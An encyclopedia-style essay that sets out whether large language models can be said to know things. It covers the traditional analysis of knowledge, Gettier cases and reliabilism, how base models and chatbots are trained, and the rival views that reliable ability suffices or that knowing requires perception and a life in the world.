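# Whether language models can be said to know things

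## What "know" ordinarily means, and what a language model is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People who use them often say that a model "knows" that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and researchers write the same way in technical papers. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such sentences are literally true, while others think they are false or only a loose way of talking.

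Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and more than a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Both groups were small, and by their own account the computer scientists understood the models better, while the philosophers better understood the theory of knowledge. It is hard to judge whether language models know things without some understanding of both subjects.

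One example of a fact is that the Koraku-en Garden, a landscape garden in western Japan, is in the city of Okayama. A printed guidebook contains a sentence stating this. A database links "Koraku-en" to "Okayama" under the heading "location". A bare language model, which is the trained network alone, assigns a high probability to "Okayama" as the next word after "The Koraku-en Garden is in the city of". A chatbot answers "Okayama" when a user asks which city the garden is in. A person gives the same answer when a friend asks her, perhaps because she has walked round the garden or once read the guidebook.

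Almost everyone would say that, of the five, the person knows that the garden is in Okayama and the guidebook does not. People disagree about the other three.

### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing a place

English uses "know" for several things. The person knows *that* the garden is in Okayama. She may also know *how* to get there from the station, and if she goes every week, she knows the garden itself, the way she might know a friend or a neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) calls the first propositional knowledge, because its object is a proposition, something either true or false. Knowing the garden itself is knowledge by acquaintance. Knowing *where* the garden is is also propositional knowledge, since it consists in knowing the proposition that answers the question.

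The dispute about language models is mostly about propositional knowledge. Hardly anyone claims that a bare model is acquainted with Okayama, and few would deny that a chatbot can do many things with words, whatever they call that ability. But philosophers disagree about where knowing how ends and knowing that begins. Piccinini and Hetherington argue that knowing that something is so is itself a form of knowing how. On their view, to know a fact is to know how to represent it, how to ground the representation in the fact, and how to use the representation to guide action when needed. If they are right, showing that a system has "only" abilities would not show that it lacks propositional knowledge, because that would depend on which abilities it has.

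Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge, in a technical sense she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies.

### Truth, belief and justification

Philosophers call "know" factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. For example, nobody can know that 84 is prime, however sure they feel, because it isn't. Allan Hazlett argues from how people actually talk that the verb is not factive. After the home team wins, for instance, spectators will say they "knew" it would lose. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) consider such remarks exaggeration. If they are right, a hallucination, which is a fluent, false statement that a model presents as fact, is never knowledge.

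Truth does nothing to tell the five holders apart, though. Where the garden is depends on the garden. All five have it right or none does, and any difference between them has to come from somewhere else. A well-known analysis adds two more conditions. On this analysis a person knows a proposition if and only if

1. the proposition is true;
2. she believes it; and
3. she is justified in believing it.

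Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainly its twentieth-century critics spelled it out.

Belief here means outright belief, the state of having settled a question in one's own mind. Someone who makes the home team the favourite but can well imagine it losing does not believe outright that it will win. Some philosophers deny that knowing something requires believing it. Colin Radford imagined a man called Albert who, in a quiz on English history, correctly gives 1603 as the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. Albert gets many of the other questions right too, but he thinks he is guessing. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it and never forgot it, yet does not believe it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel later found evidence that many ordinary speakers react the same way.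 Other philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure of his answer to know it. Albert resembles, at least on the surface, a system that produces correct answers without any sign of outright belief.

Justification is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess. If William convinces himself for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true, but he didn't know the coin would land tails. Most philosophers don't require the believer to have actually given an argument, though the word "justification" may suggest it. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five is ten, and wouldn't know how, but they still know it.

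In some everyday settings, speakers seem to drop the justification condition. John Hawthorne gives the example of asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. One might think the right number is just the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers accept a second, lightweight sense of "know" because of such cases, while others treat this use as loose talk. Even the lightweight sense requires a true belief, so giving the right answer would not be enough for a chatbot to count as knowing.

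In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short article that persuaded nearly all epistemologists that the three conditions together are not enough. In one of his two cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and from this he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has no idea where Brown is and picked Barcelona at random, but the inference is valid, since an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Now suppose that Jones doesn't own a Ford and drives a rented one, but that Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's statement is then true, but only because of the half for which he had no evidence. He believes it, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something for which he had good evidence. All three conditions hold, yet almost nobody wants to say that Smith knows the statement is true.

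John Turri describes one way to construct such cases, which is to have someone deduce a true conclusion from a justified false belief. Suppose a travel agent who has never been wrong before gives a traveller a list headed "Gardens of Okayama". This time he has put the heading on a list of gardens in Kyoto that includes Koraku-en only because of a typing slip. The traveller concludes that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and she is right only because the two mistakes happen to cancel out. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the analysis since 1963, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of them has succeeded.

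### Whether the knower must have the reasons

If the person remembers that the garden is in Okayama but has forgotten how she learned it, philosophers disagree about whether her belief is still justified. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states internal to the believer. On one common version, she must be able to find these states by introspection, so she needs something she can call on now, perhaps the clear impression of remembering. Externalists let other facts count. The best-known externalists, the reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer is aware of this. A reliabilist would therefore say that her belief is justified if her memory for places is good.

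Some reliabilists replace justification with reliability as a condition for knowledge. In the simplest version, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, she believes it, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. Fred Dretske thought this kind of approach better accommodates knowledge in non-human animals, which presumably cannot review the grounds for their beliefs. It understandably also appeals to people who want to allow that machines can know things, although a machine would still need to have beliefs.

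It does not solve Gettier's problem. In a much-discussed case, Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but he still seems to be right by luck.

Timothy Williamson holds that knowing is a basic mental state, and he rejects attempts to define it in terms of simpler parts. He explains belief in terms of knowledge, not the reverse. As Fierro and colleagues summarise him, a belief is an attempt at knowing. Someone who believes that the tree in front of her is a sequoia acts as if she knew it. Anyone who follows Williamson therefore has no list of conditions to test a chatbot against. Whether a machine can know things becomes part of the larger question of whether it can have mental states at all.

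### What a language model is

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the machinery without much mathematics. A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number attached to it, its weight. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. A mechanism called attention lets the numbers for one token take up information from the others, so that what the network computes at "city of" can depend on "Koraku-en" a few words earlier. At the far end comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

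P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

At the start of training these probabilities are useless. An algorithm then feeds the network a stretch of real text, measures how badly its probabilities fitted the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. If enough of that text concerns Koraku-en, the trained network gives "Okayama" a much higher probability than "Kyoto" in the example sentence. If the fact can be said to be in the network, it is in the combined effect of a great many weights, and nobody can look it up there as they could a row in a database.

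This first stage produces what engineers call a base model. It is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. The model itself outputs only a set of probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a separate program has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again.

To make a chatbot, engineers usually train the bare model further, first on curated examples of prompts with suitable responses and then on people's rankings of the model's own responses. The most advanced models go through another stage, in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before the answer. The model then runs inside a program that samples its output and takes turns with a user. The extra training may affect whether the model can be said to know things. The bare model is trained to continue a text as it actually continues, whether or not the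 text is true. People who rank responses presumably prefer accurate ones, so the later training selects at least partly for factual accuracy.

An agent system connects the model to tools such as search engines, databases or other software, which it can use to act and check results. When a user asks the question about the garden, such a system may retrieve a map and take the answer from there. The answer would then be right even if the model's weights had made Kyoto the more likely answer.

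"The model" can mean the bare model, the chatbot or the agent system, and people who argue about what "the model" knows do not always mean the same one. It is fair to say that the bare model only outputs probabilities, but this describes the chatbot poorly. Of the three, only the agent system may be able to look things up.

The objective used to train a language model does not fully describe what the trained model does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a network trained to predict the next token only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, understand or know. That argument also leaves out the training that comes after next-token prediction. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but it does not follow that animals do nothing else. Rejecting the argument does not show that a model can reason, understand or know. To find out, one has to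 examine the trained system.

### Three meanings of "awareness"

Some people argue that models don't know anything because they aren't aware of anything. "Aware" can mean at least three things here.

A state has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for the visitor when she recalls the garden and pictures its lawns and pond. A system has *access awareness* of information if it can use that information to report, reason and control its actions. The visitor can say "Okayama", work out from it which train she needs, and board that train. A system has *metacognition* if it tracks its own states, such as whether it has an answer. Before she names the city, the visitor can tell that she will be able to name it, and that she would be stuck if asked about some other garden.

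When a person remembers something clearly, the three usually occur together, which is probably why we use one word for all of them. But one can occur without the others. Albert had the date available, since he produced it, but he was wrong about whether he had it. A database that returns "no record" for a garden missing from its tables tracks, very crudely, whether it holds an answer, though hardly anyone thinks a database has conscious experiences.

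Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be phenomenally conscious. The public may disagree. In a survey of US adults by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT. Neither finding settles whether language models have access awareness or metacognition, which concern what a system can do with its information.

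### The rival positions

The most generous position is that reliable ability is enough for knowledge. On this basis, *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) credits language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in using an instrument successfully, here to generate the next word. *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, objects to treating models as agents. It belongs to a wider position that knowing requires perception and a life in the world. A third group holds that nothing can know unless it is aware, in one of the senses just given. Others maintain that "know" should stay close to its ordinary use, which grew up among people talking about people. Some researchers want a definition that a test can decide, for instance that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in "The capital of Germany is __".

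## The view that reliable ability is enough for knowledge

The most generous view of language models judges what they know the way a teacher judges what a student knows. If a student can say where Koraku-en is, answers most questions about other Japanese gardens correctly, and still answers correctly when the teacher rewords a question, the teacher concludes that the student knows about Japanese gardens. On this view, chatbots know an enormous variety of things because they correctly answer questions about them.

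People who hold this view disagree about why the answers matter. Some think the ability to give them is itself a kind of knowledge. Others think it is only very good evidence of knowledge.

### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul, a psychologist and a philosopher at Yale, take the ability itself to be a kind of knowledge. They define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A language model shows that it has instrumental knowledge of a proposition if it can infer the proposition spontaneously in response to a prompt and can also do a wide range of other tasks. A program that could only produce "Okayama" wouldn't qualify.

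Yildirim and Paul's explanation of how a network gets such abilities starts from the variety of its training text. A long article followed by the abbreviation "TL;DR" usually has a summary after it, and a French sentence next to an English one is often its translation. A network that can identify the task in a passage, such as summarizing or translating, will predict the next word better. They call this inferring the task structure, and they think it takes a model beyond the rules and patterns of a language.

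Reliable ability may still leave a model well short of "worldly knowledge." Worldly knowledge of a proposition requires grasping it by using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents. But a program might translate well because it has learned how the words and phrases of two languages correspond, without representing anything of the physical world that both languages describe.

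In 2023 Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times they asked. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. A person who pictures the objects wouldn't change her answer because of the new words. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model might have been using patterns in how words occur together in text to compare how plausible the phrases were, a method that works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

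A single pair of questions put to an old model proves little, but it shows a gap in the definition of instrumental knowledge. GPT-4 inferred the right proposition from one prompt and its opposite from another. The definition doesn't specify how many rewordings a system has to handle correctly, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 had instrumental knowledge of the proposition. The location of Koraku-en is probably an easier case than the ball and the box, since the name of a garden has few synonyms.

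### Paul's three conditions

Paul returned to the subject in a solo paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. She starts from a broad idea of knowledge, on which knowing something means possessing information and using it to guide action. She treats both language and next-word generation as instruments for doing this. She then rebuilds the traditional analysis of knowledge around the use of instruments, replacing ordinary belief with instrumental belief and ordinary justification with "proper use", meaning use that reliably gets things right.

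Applied to the garden, this gives roughly the following. A chatbot knows instrumentally that Koraku-en is in Okayama only if

1. Koraku-en is in Okayama;
2. the chatbot has the instrumental belief that it is, so that it holds this information and draws on it when it generates words about the garden; and
3. it generates those words by a proper, reliable use of next-word generation.

The first condition is met because Koraku-en is in Okayama. Evidence for the second would be a pattern of answers. The chatbot should also name Okayama when a user asks which station to get off at, and it should object when a user puts the garden in Kyoto. The third condition is a form of reliabilism, applied to an instrument instead of the usual memory or eyesight. It concerns how the chatbot handles questions of this sort in general. Tokyo, for example, has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen. A chatbot that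 sent visitors to Okayama for that one would be relying on a crude association between words, even though the same association gives the right answer about Koraku-en. Only measurement can show how reliable chatbots are.

Paul calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient. A system that fails any of them doesn't know, but one that meets all three might still lack something knowledge requires. The conditions don't include perception or consciousness, and a critic who thinks knowing requires them can propose adding them. So the conditions don't establish that any chatbot knows anything. They do describe, fairly precisely, a state that a chatbot could be in and that resembles knowledge in several respects. Paul also argues that we should revise our concept of knowledge to include this state.

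### Thermostats and coffee pots

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, which the thermostat uses very reliably to control the heating. If knowing is possessing information and using it to guide action, it is hard to see why the thermostat doesn't know that the room is cold. Much the same goes for a coffee pot that keeps itself at the right temperature.

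To exclude such devices, Paul requires a use of information that is "adaptive, generative, goal-directed". Whether this requirement is fair depends on what the three terms mean.

The term "goal-directed" doesn't help much, because engineers have long used the thermostat as their standard example of a goal-directed machine. It acts to bring the room back to a set temperature. Defining a real goal as something the system wants or represents to itself would exclude the thermostat. But whether a language model has goals of that kind is as controversial as whether it knows things, so this definition would assume an answer to the question.

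The term "adaptive" distinguishes language models from thermostats a little better. An old thermostat doesn't adapt at all, but some newer ones learn when a household gets up, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. The model can still adapt within a conversation, where it can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This is more impressive than the thermostat's adaptation, though the difference looks like one of degree.

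Paul's phrase can be read in a way that separates language models from coffee pots without assuming what she wants to show, mainly because of the word "generative". A thermostat has two outputs, while a language model can produce sensible responses to sentences that nobody has written before. An observer can check this without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

It is less clear why being generative should matter to knowledge of a single fact. A person who knew hardly anything else could still know where Koraku-en is. Perhaps the best answer is that a wide range of appropriate responses shows that the system has the information in a form it can put to different uses, whereas the thermostat can use its information for only one thing. But a database is an intermediate case. It is somewhat generative, because it can combine its tables to answer queries nobody anticipated, and it is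 unclear from Paul's phrase how generative a system must be to know something.

### Whether a model can use what it is

Calling next-word generation an instrument raises a different problem. An instrument needs a user separate from itself, as a hammer needs a carpenter. But all the bare model does is assign probabilities to the next word, so there seems to be nothing left over to be the user. Goddu and colleagues object along these lines that the knowledge belongs to whoever makes and uses the tool.

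People do use parts of themselves. A singer uses her voice, and it makes sense to say so because she can also keep quiet, or use the same voice to call her dog. If the network infers the task and then adjusts its predictions to fit it, one could say that the part that infers the task uses the part that produces the words, but by that standard the metal strip in the thermostat also uses the switch.

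Adding the rest of the chatbot doesn't obviously supply something that uses the network's word generation either. The program around the network only runs a simple loop, and nobody would credit that loop with knowing about gardens. An agent system is a better candidate, because it can generate words to query a search engine, check the results, and try something else if they are no good. It makes sense to say that such a system uses word generation for a purpose.

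For the bare model, it would be simpler to drop the idea of a user. Yildirim and Paul's 2023 definition only requires a system to know things in virtue of its abilities, and one can have an ability without using it as a tool, as a swimmer doesn't use swimming to swim. Without a user, the word "instrumental" explains nothing, and we are left with the view that reliable ability is enough for knowledge.

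### From answering to knowing

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue, without relying on a definition of knowledge, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with what they think anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands the question when you ask it for the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. They then add principles that connect one mental feature with another. The two that matter most here are that something knows things about a subject if it reliably gives correct answers to varied questions about it, and that whatever it knows, it also believes. Other principles lead from answering to acting, and from there to intentions and goals.

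Belief is the conclusion of this argument, whereas on the traditional analysis one would have to establish belief before attributing knowledge. Cappelen and Dever think starting with a theory is nearly always a mistake. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the grammar.

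Defenders of this view don't think knowledge consists in giving correct answers, but they regard correct answers as strong evidence of it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, imagining a system that answers perfectly and understands nothing shows only that the evidence could mislead us, which we already knew. In their view, the sceptic has to name something that language models lack and show that nothing can know without it.

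Cappelen and Dever describe a person, Adam, who agrees that a chatbot answers questions but refuses to infer that it knows anything. They object that Adam can't explain why we give students tests, and that he needs a reason if he makes an exception for machines. They also think he leaves the chatbot's success unexplained. If Claude doesn't know the capital of Spain, its correct answer looks like a fluke, and Adam has no reason to expect another correct one.

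The complaint about students is a good one, but the one about flukes seems too strong. Adam can say that the network's weights carry information from a great deal of text, most of it accurate on such matters, which is a good reason to expect more correct answers. Although an atlas isn't right by fluke, nobody thinks it knows where Madrid is. Cappelen and Dever could reply that Claude answers questions and an atlas doesn't. That may be so, but then their argument depends almost entirely on the opening observation that the chatbot really understands and answers.

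They defend that observation by pointing out how reliably people distinguish things with minds from things without them, and if pressed, they would put that reliability well over 99%. People rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinking being or a neighbour for a mindless one. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that used simple rules to produce canned replies, did not fool people for long.

Our record of judging what has a mind consists almost entirely of easy cases, such as refrigerators. Until recently, nothing without a mind could keep up a long and sensible conversation, so sensible conversation was an excellent sign of a mind. Engineers have since trained networks on vast amounts of human writing to produce more text like it. Nobody knows how reliable our judgement is about these networks, and the easy cases don't help us find out. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026)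 raises the related worry that our knowledge of how ChatGPT works gives us a rival explanation of why it talks as it does. We have no such explanation for other people.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more cautious version. They hold that the ordinary practice of describing chatbots in mental terms gives us some reason to do so, though further evidence could defeat it. They limit this to states that we can understand in "metaphysically undemanding" terms, including knowledge and belief, and ask for much greater caution about phenomenal consciousness. This is easier to accept than the conclusion that ChatGPT is an agent on a par with humans, but it will not persuade the many critics who think that knowledge is itself demanding.

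If right answers are evidence of knowledge, wrong answers ought to be evidence against it. Cappelen and Dever reply that children also make things up and say things for no reason, and that we don't conclude that children have no minds. Grzankowski and colleagues add that a failure may have a cause other than a missing capacity. For example, language models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because the word may reach the network as three tokens rather than separate letters. Both replies support the claim that a chatbot has *some* knowledge, but they give less support to the claim that it knows a particular fact. If a chatbot places the garden Koraku-en in Okayama in one conversation and in Kyoto in the next, the most natural conclusion is that it doesn't know where the garden is, however much else it knows.

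### What a chatbot's evidence might be

Cappelen and Dever also respond to the objection that a chatbot has no justification for what it says because it can't go and look. If a user mentions that her car is red, the chatbot's later answer about the colour rests on her testimony. But they think it is too simple to say that the training text told the model where Koraku-en is in the same way. During training the network doesn't yet understand English, and nobody can learn something by being told it in a language they don't understand.

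Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way may itself be evidence for the model. A competent speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to say why. She has gained this intuition from long exposure to the language, and we accept it as evidence. Perhaps the model's inclination to write "Okayama" plays a similar role. Cappelen and Dever compare this inclination to a sense that people lack, and they admit that it might be evidence only if we use the word more broadly than usual.

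Speakers' reactions are a good guide to what is grammatical in their language because grammaticality depends largely on what speakers find acceptable. The location of a garden doesn't depend on what anyone is inclined to say, which weakens the comparison. An inclination to write "Okayama" is evidence of the garden's location only if such inclinations tend to match the facts, so the argument again depends on reliability.

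### Interpretationism

Daniel Dennett's interpretationism makes it much easier to infer belief from behaviour. On this view, roughly, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. David Lewis and Donald Davidson held related views, on which, as Grzankowski and colleagues put it, having a mind is being interpretable against a backdrop of rationality and truth. If I assume that a chatbot believes Koraku-en is in Okayama and wants to help me, I can predict what it will tell me about trains, hotels and day trips. For an interpretationist, there is no further question of whether it *really* has the belief.

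Dennett's account gives the generous view a sufficient condition, at least for belief, which neither Paul's conditions nor Cappelen and Dever's evidence provides. It also explains why nobody needs to look inside the system. But it does little to explain how one believer differs from another, and Dennett himself saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a believer.

Paul complains that interpretationism is too coarse, and the ball and box example may illustrate what she means. Anyone who credited GPT-4 with a belief about balls and boxes would have predicted its first ten answers correctly but most of the next ten wrongly. Her distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge at least suggests where to expect the failure, since a system that relies on familiar phrases should do badly with unfamiliar ones.

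An interpretationist could answer that the failure was also behaviour, and that a good interpreter would now attribute a narrower belief. This is fair, but the interpreter can make that correction only after the failure. The complaint has more force where two systems have behaved alike so far for different reasons. That difference matters to someone who wants to know which rewording will make the system fail, though not to someone who only wants a right answer about Koraku-en.

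### "It only predicts the next token"

People often dismiss all of this by saying that a language model is just a sophisticated autocomplete, which is more or less the redescription fallacy again. Cappelen and Dever call the general pattern the "just an X" fallacy. For example, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

A more careful sceptic would add that token prediction fully explains everything the model does, so we don't need to mention knowledge. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted what she meant to deny, and if it doesn't, she has assumed her conclusion. This seems a little unfair to her, because she can describe the facts in terms both sides accept, such as that the model produced the word "Okayama" after a certain question, and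 ask what best explains them. Her real difficulty is that "it predicts the next token" doesn't explain much. For example, it doesn't explain why this network gives "Okayama" a higher probability than "Kyoto". To explain that, we have to mention that the network carries information about the garden, and then we can ask whether carrying and using it in this way amounts to knowledge.

The strongest form of the worry is about performance. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that the goal of language models' training can be used to predict where they will do badly. They found surprising difficulties with tasks as simple as counting words or reversing a list. Models have improved a lot since then, but the method is sound, and it gives a reason to expect a model's abilities to be patchy in ways that a person's are not. Anyone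 who bases knowledge on reliable ability has to take this seriously, though patchiness doesn't show that a model lacks the abilities where it does perform well.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, look more closely at what predicting the next token involves. The error that training reduces is called the loss, and for each token it is:

loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

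If the text continues with "Okayama" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). If the network gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

Gomes and Shyam connect this with a way of testing whether a sentence belongs to a language. They treat a language L as a set of strings, and use a construction known as the derivative of L with respect to a token w. Taken from the right, it is the set of all strings that become members of L when we put w at the end:

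∂L/∂w = { s : s followed by w is in L }

The string "The Koraku-en Garden is in the city of" is in the derivative of L with respect to "Okayama", because adding "Okayama" completes a sentence of L. If we can keep removing tokens from the end until we reach the empty string, we have shown that the whole sentence belongs to L. Training uses exactly these pairs of a removed token and the text before it. Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a method for acquiring a language, and that it implies nothing about what the network can do with the language afterwards.

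A network that learned only which strings are English, however, would not learn where any garden is, because "The Koraku-en Garden is in the city of Kyoto" is a good English sentence even though the garden is in Okayama. The network can learn such facts because L here is the training text, which presumably places the garden in Okayama much more often than in Kyoto.

Gomes and Shyam's other argument comes from knowledge-first epistemology, Williamson's approach of explaining other things in terms of knowledge. They follow Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge that we use to infer further knowledge. How someone came to know a thing doesn't matter when she infers something else from it. A reader can learn from the guidebook where Koraku-en is and work out which train to take, though she has never seen the garden. People have put an immense amount of what they knew into writing.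 Gomes and Shyam infer that having only text to go on does not prevent a system from knowing about the world.

This argument works well as an answer to the claim that indirect contact is never enough. But on Bird's account, a knower builds on what she already knows, and a network knows nothing at the start of training. The argument needs an explanation of how the writers' knowledge becomes knowledge for the network, and it doesn't include one. It is also a little odd that Gomes and Shyam describe knowledge as justified true belief, an analysis that Williamson rejects. They also say that refuting the slogans implies nothing positive about what current systems can do.

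Several researchers think that compression could provide the missing step. A network has too few weights to store its training text word for word, so it has to find regularities in the text. One good way to predict what people write is to represent the things they write about. Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that language is especially suitable for this because it already contains abstractions that many people have worked out over generations. In their view, any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, that takes in enough language will learn a compressed model of the world.

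Some evidence suggests that this can happen on a small scale. Yildirim and Paul report that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on sequences of moves from randomly played games of Othello. The researchers could then read the whole board state from the activity inside the network. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. A system that "only predicts the next token" had evidently come to represent a board in order to do so. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the model had over a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes a leap of faith to expect the same of models that learn from ordinary text about the whole world.

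### The verdict on the five holders

The printed guidebook is the only candidate for knowledge that all supporters of this view reject. It contains the information that Koraku-en is in Okayama but does not use it.

The database is harder to exclude, because its entry is true and its retrieval is reliable. Paul can exclude it only by saying that it isn't generative enough. Cappelen and Dever's principle about answering, read literally, seems to cover any large geographical database with a search box, unless they deny that a database understands or answers anything. An interpretationist can say that treating the database as a believer gains us nothing, because we can predict it just as well from its design. All three can avoid the conclusion that the database knows where the garden is, but on each view it still comes fairly close to counting as knowing.

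Yildirim and Paul would say that the bare model knows things, at least instrumentally. They point out that a few examples in the prompt can sometimes bring its performance close to that of a model with further training, which suggests that the bare model already had much of the ability. Cappelen and Dever have less evidence that it knows things, because their argument starts from watching a system answer questions. A bare model given a question about Koraku-en may well continue with five more questions, as if it were completing a quiz.

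The chatbot knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama if it reliably gives the right answer and can use the information in other answers. Cappelen and Dever would say so without reservation. Such a chatbot also meets the conditions Paul has stated, though there may be others. The person knows it too. If the person can also picture where the city is and how she would get to the garden, Yildirim and Paul would say she has worldly knowledge of it, which they expect a language model to have only in a limited or partial form.

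## The view that knowing requires perception and a life in the world

Some philosophers think that only a creature that perceives the world and has a life in it can know anything, so a chatbot knows nothing however many questions it answers correctly. A person who knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama can go and see it, and if she misjudges how far away it is, she may miss her train home. A chatbot doesn't travel, so the same mistake has no such consequence for it.

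### The map and the abacus

Goddu and colleagues state this view in a two-page 2024 letter disputing the claim that language models have instrumental knowledge. They compare a model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, and to an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge needed to make and use such things belongs to the people who make and use them.

They first object that talk of instrumental knowledge treats a model as an agent. A model has no goals of its own, just as a map has no destination to reach and an abacus has no debts to pay. When ChatGPT drafts a report, both the task and the standard for judging the draft are the user's. ChatGPT is a "pretend subject" that real subjects have built to seem like one of them. They add that, strictly speaking, language models don't do anything.

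But something can know things even when people use it for their own ends. Customs officers train dogs to find drugs, and a dog that stops at a suitcase seems to know that something is in it, even though the officers set the task and the standard of success. The natural reply is that the dog also has ends of its own, such as getting its dinner. That seems right, but then ChatGPT's problem is lacking a life rather than being a tool. The letter mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it.

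Goddu and colleagues also object that no amount of prediction could give someone the idea of one thing making another happen. A person who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns when it finds that its own actions change what happens, as when a rat presses a lever and gets food. Guessing the next word, they argue, is not an ability of this kind.

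The traffic light example rests on a sound mathematical point. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | barometer low) is the probability of a storm when the barometer happens to be low, and P(storm | do(barometer low)) is its probability when somebody pushes the needle down. The first is high, but the second is no higher than on any other day. In general, nobody can work out the second kind of probability from the first without assuming something about what causes what.

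However, unlike the lights on the wall, a model's training text contains countless reports of what people did and what happened next, and it often states causes outright. The woman watching the wall could learn about the traffic light from a note under her door. The letter traces our idea of cause to experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions", and text is full of other people's actions. The objection would have to be that a system that had never acted couldn't understand the note. The letter also considers only prediction. Engineers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which is much closer to the rat and the lever because the model tries something, such as writing a program, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

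Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compared models with children on problems that required inventing a new tool or discovering an unfamiliar causal structure. Their findings suggested that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to innovate in these ways. The study tested 2023 models, and inventing a tool is very different from knowing which city a garden is in. Even if the causal objection succeeds, it may not apply to knowledge of plain facts like this.

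### Knowing as something a living creature does

Noë and Thompson are prominent defenders of enactivism, the view that perceiving and thinking are things a creature does in dealing with its surroundings. Seeing that a lantern is round, for instance, involves a practical grasp of how its look would change if one walked past it. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson discusses much simpler creatures, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only for something that must feed itself to stay alive, so the bacterium's way of living gives its surroundings a significance they would otherwise lack. Human knowledge, on this view, is a far more elaborate development of the same relation between a creature and its surroundings.

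Enactivists often cite a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who reared pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other round in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walking kittens could guide themselves by sight, while the carried ones didn't put out a paw to meet an approaching surface or avoid an apparent drop. *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, 2025) makes a related point about babies, in reply to a proposal that likened their helpless months to the training of a large neural network.

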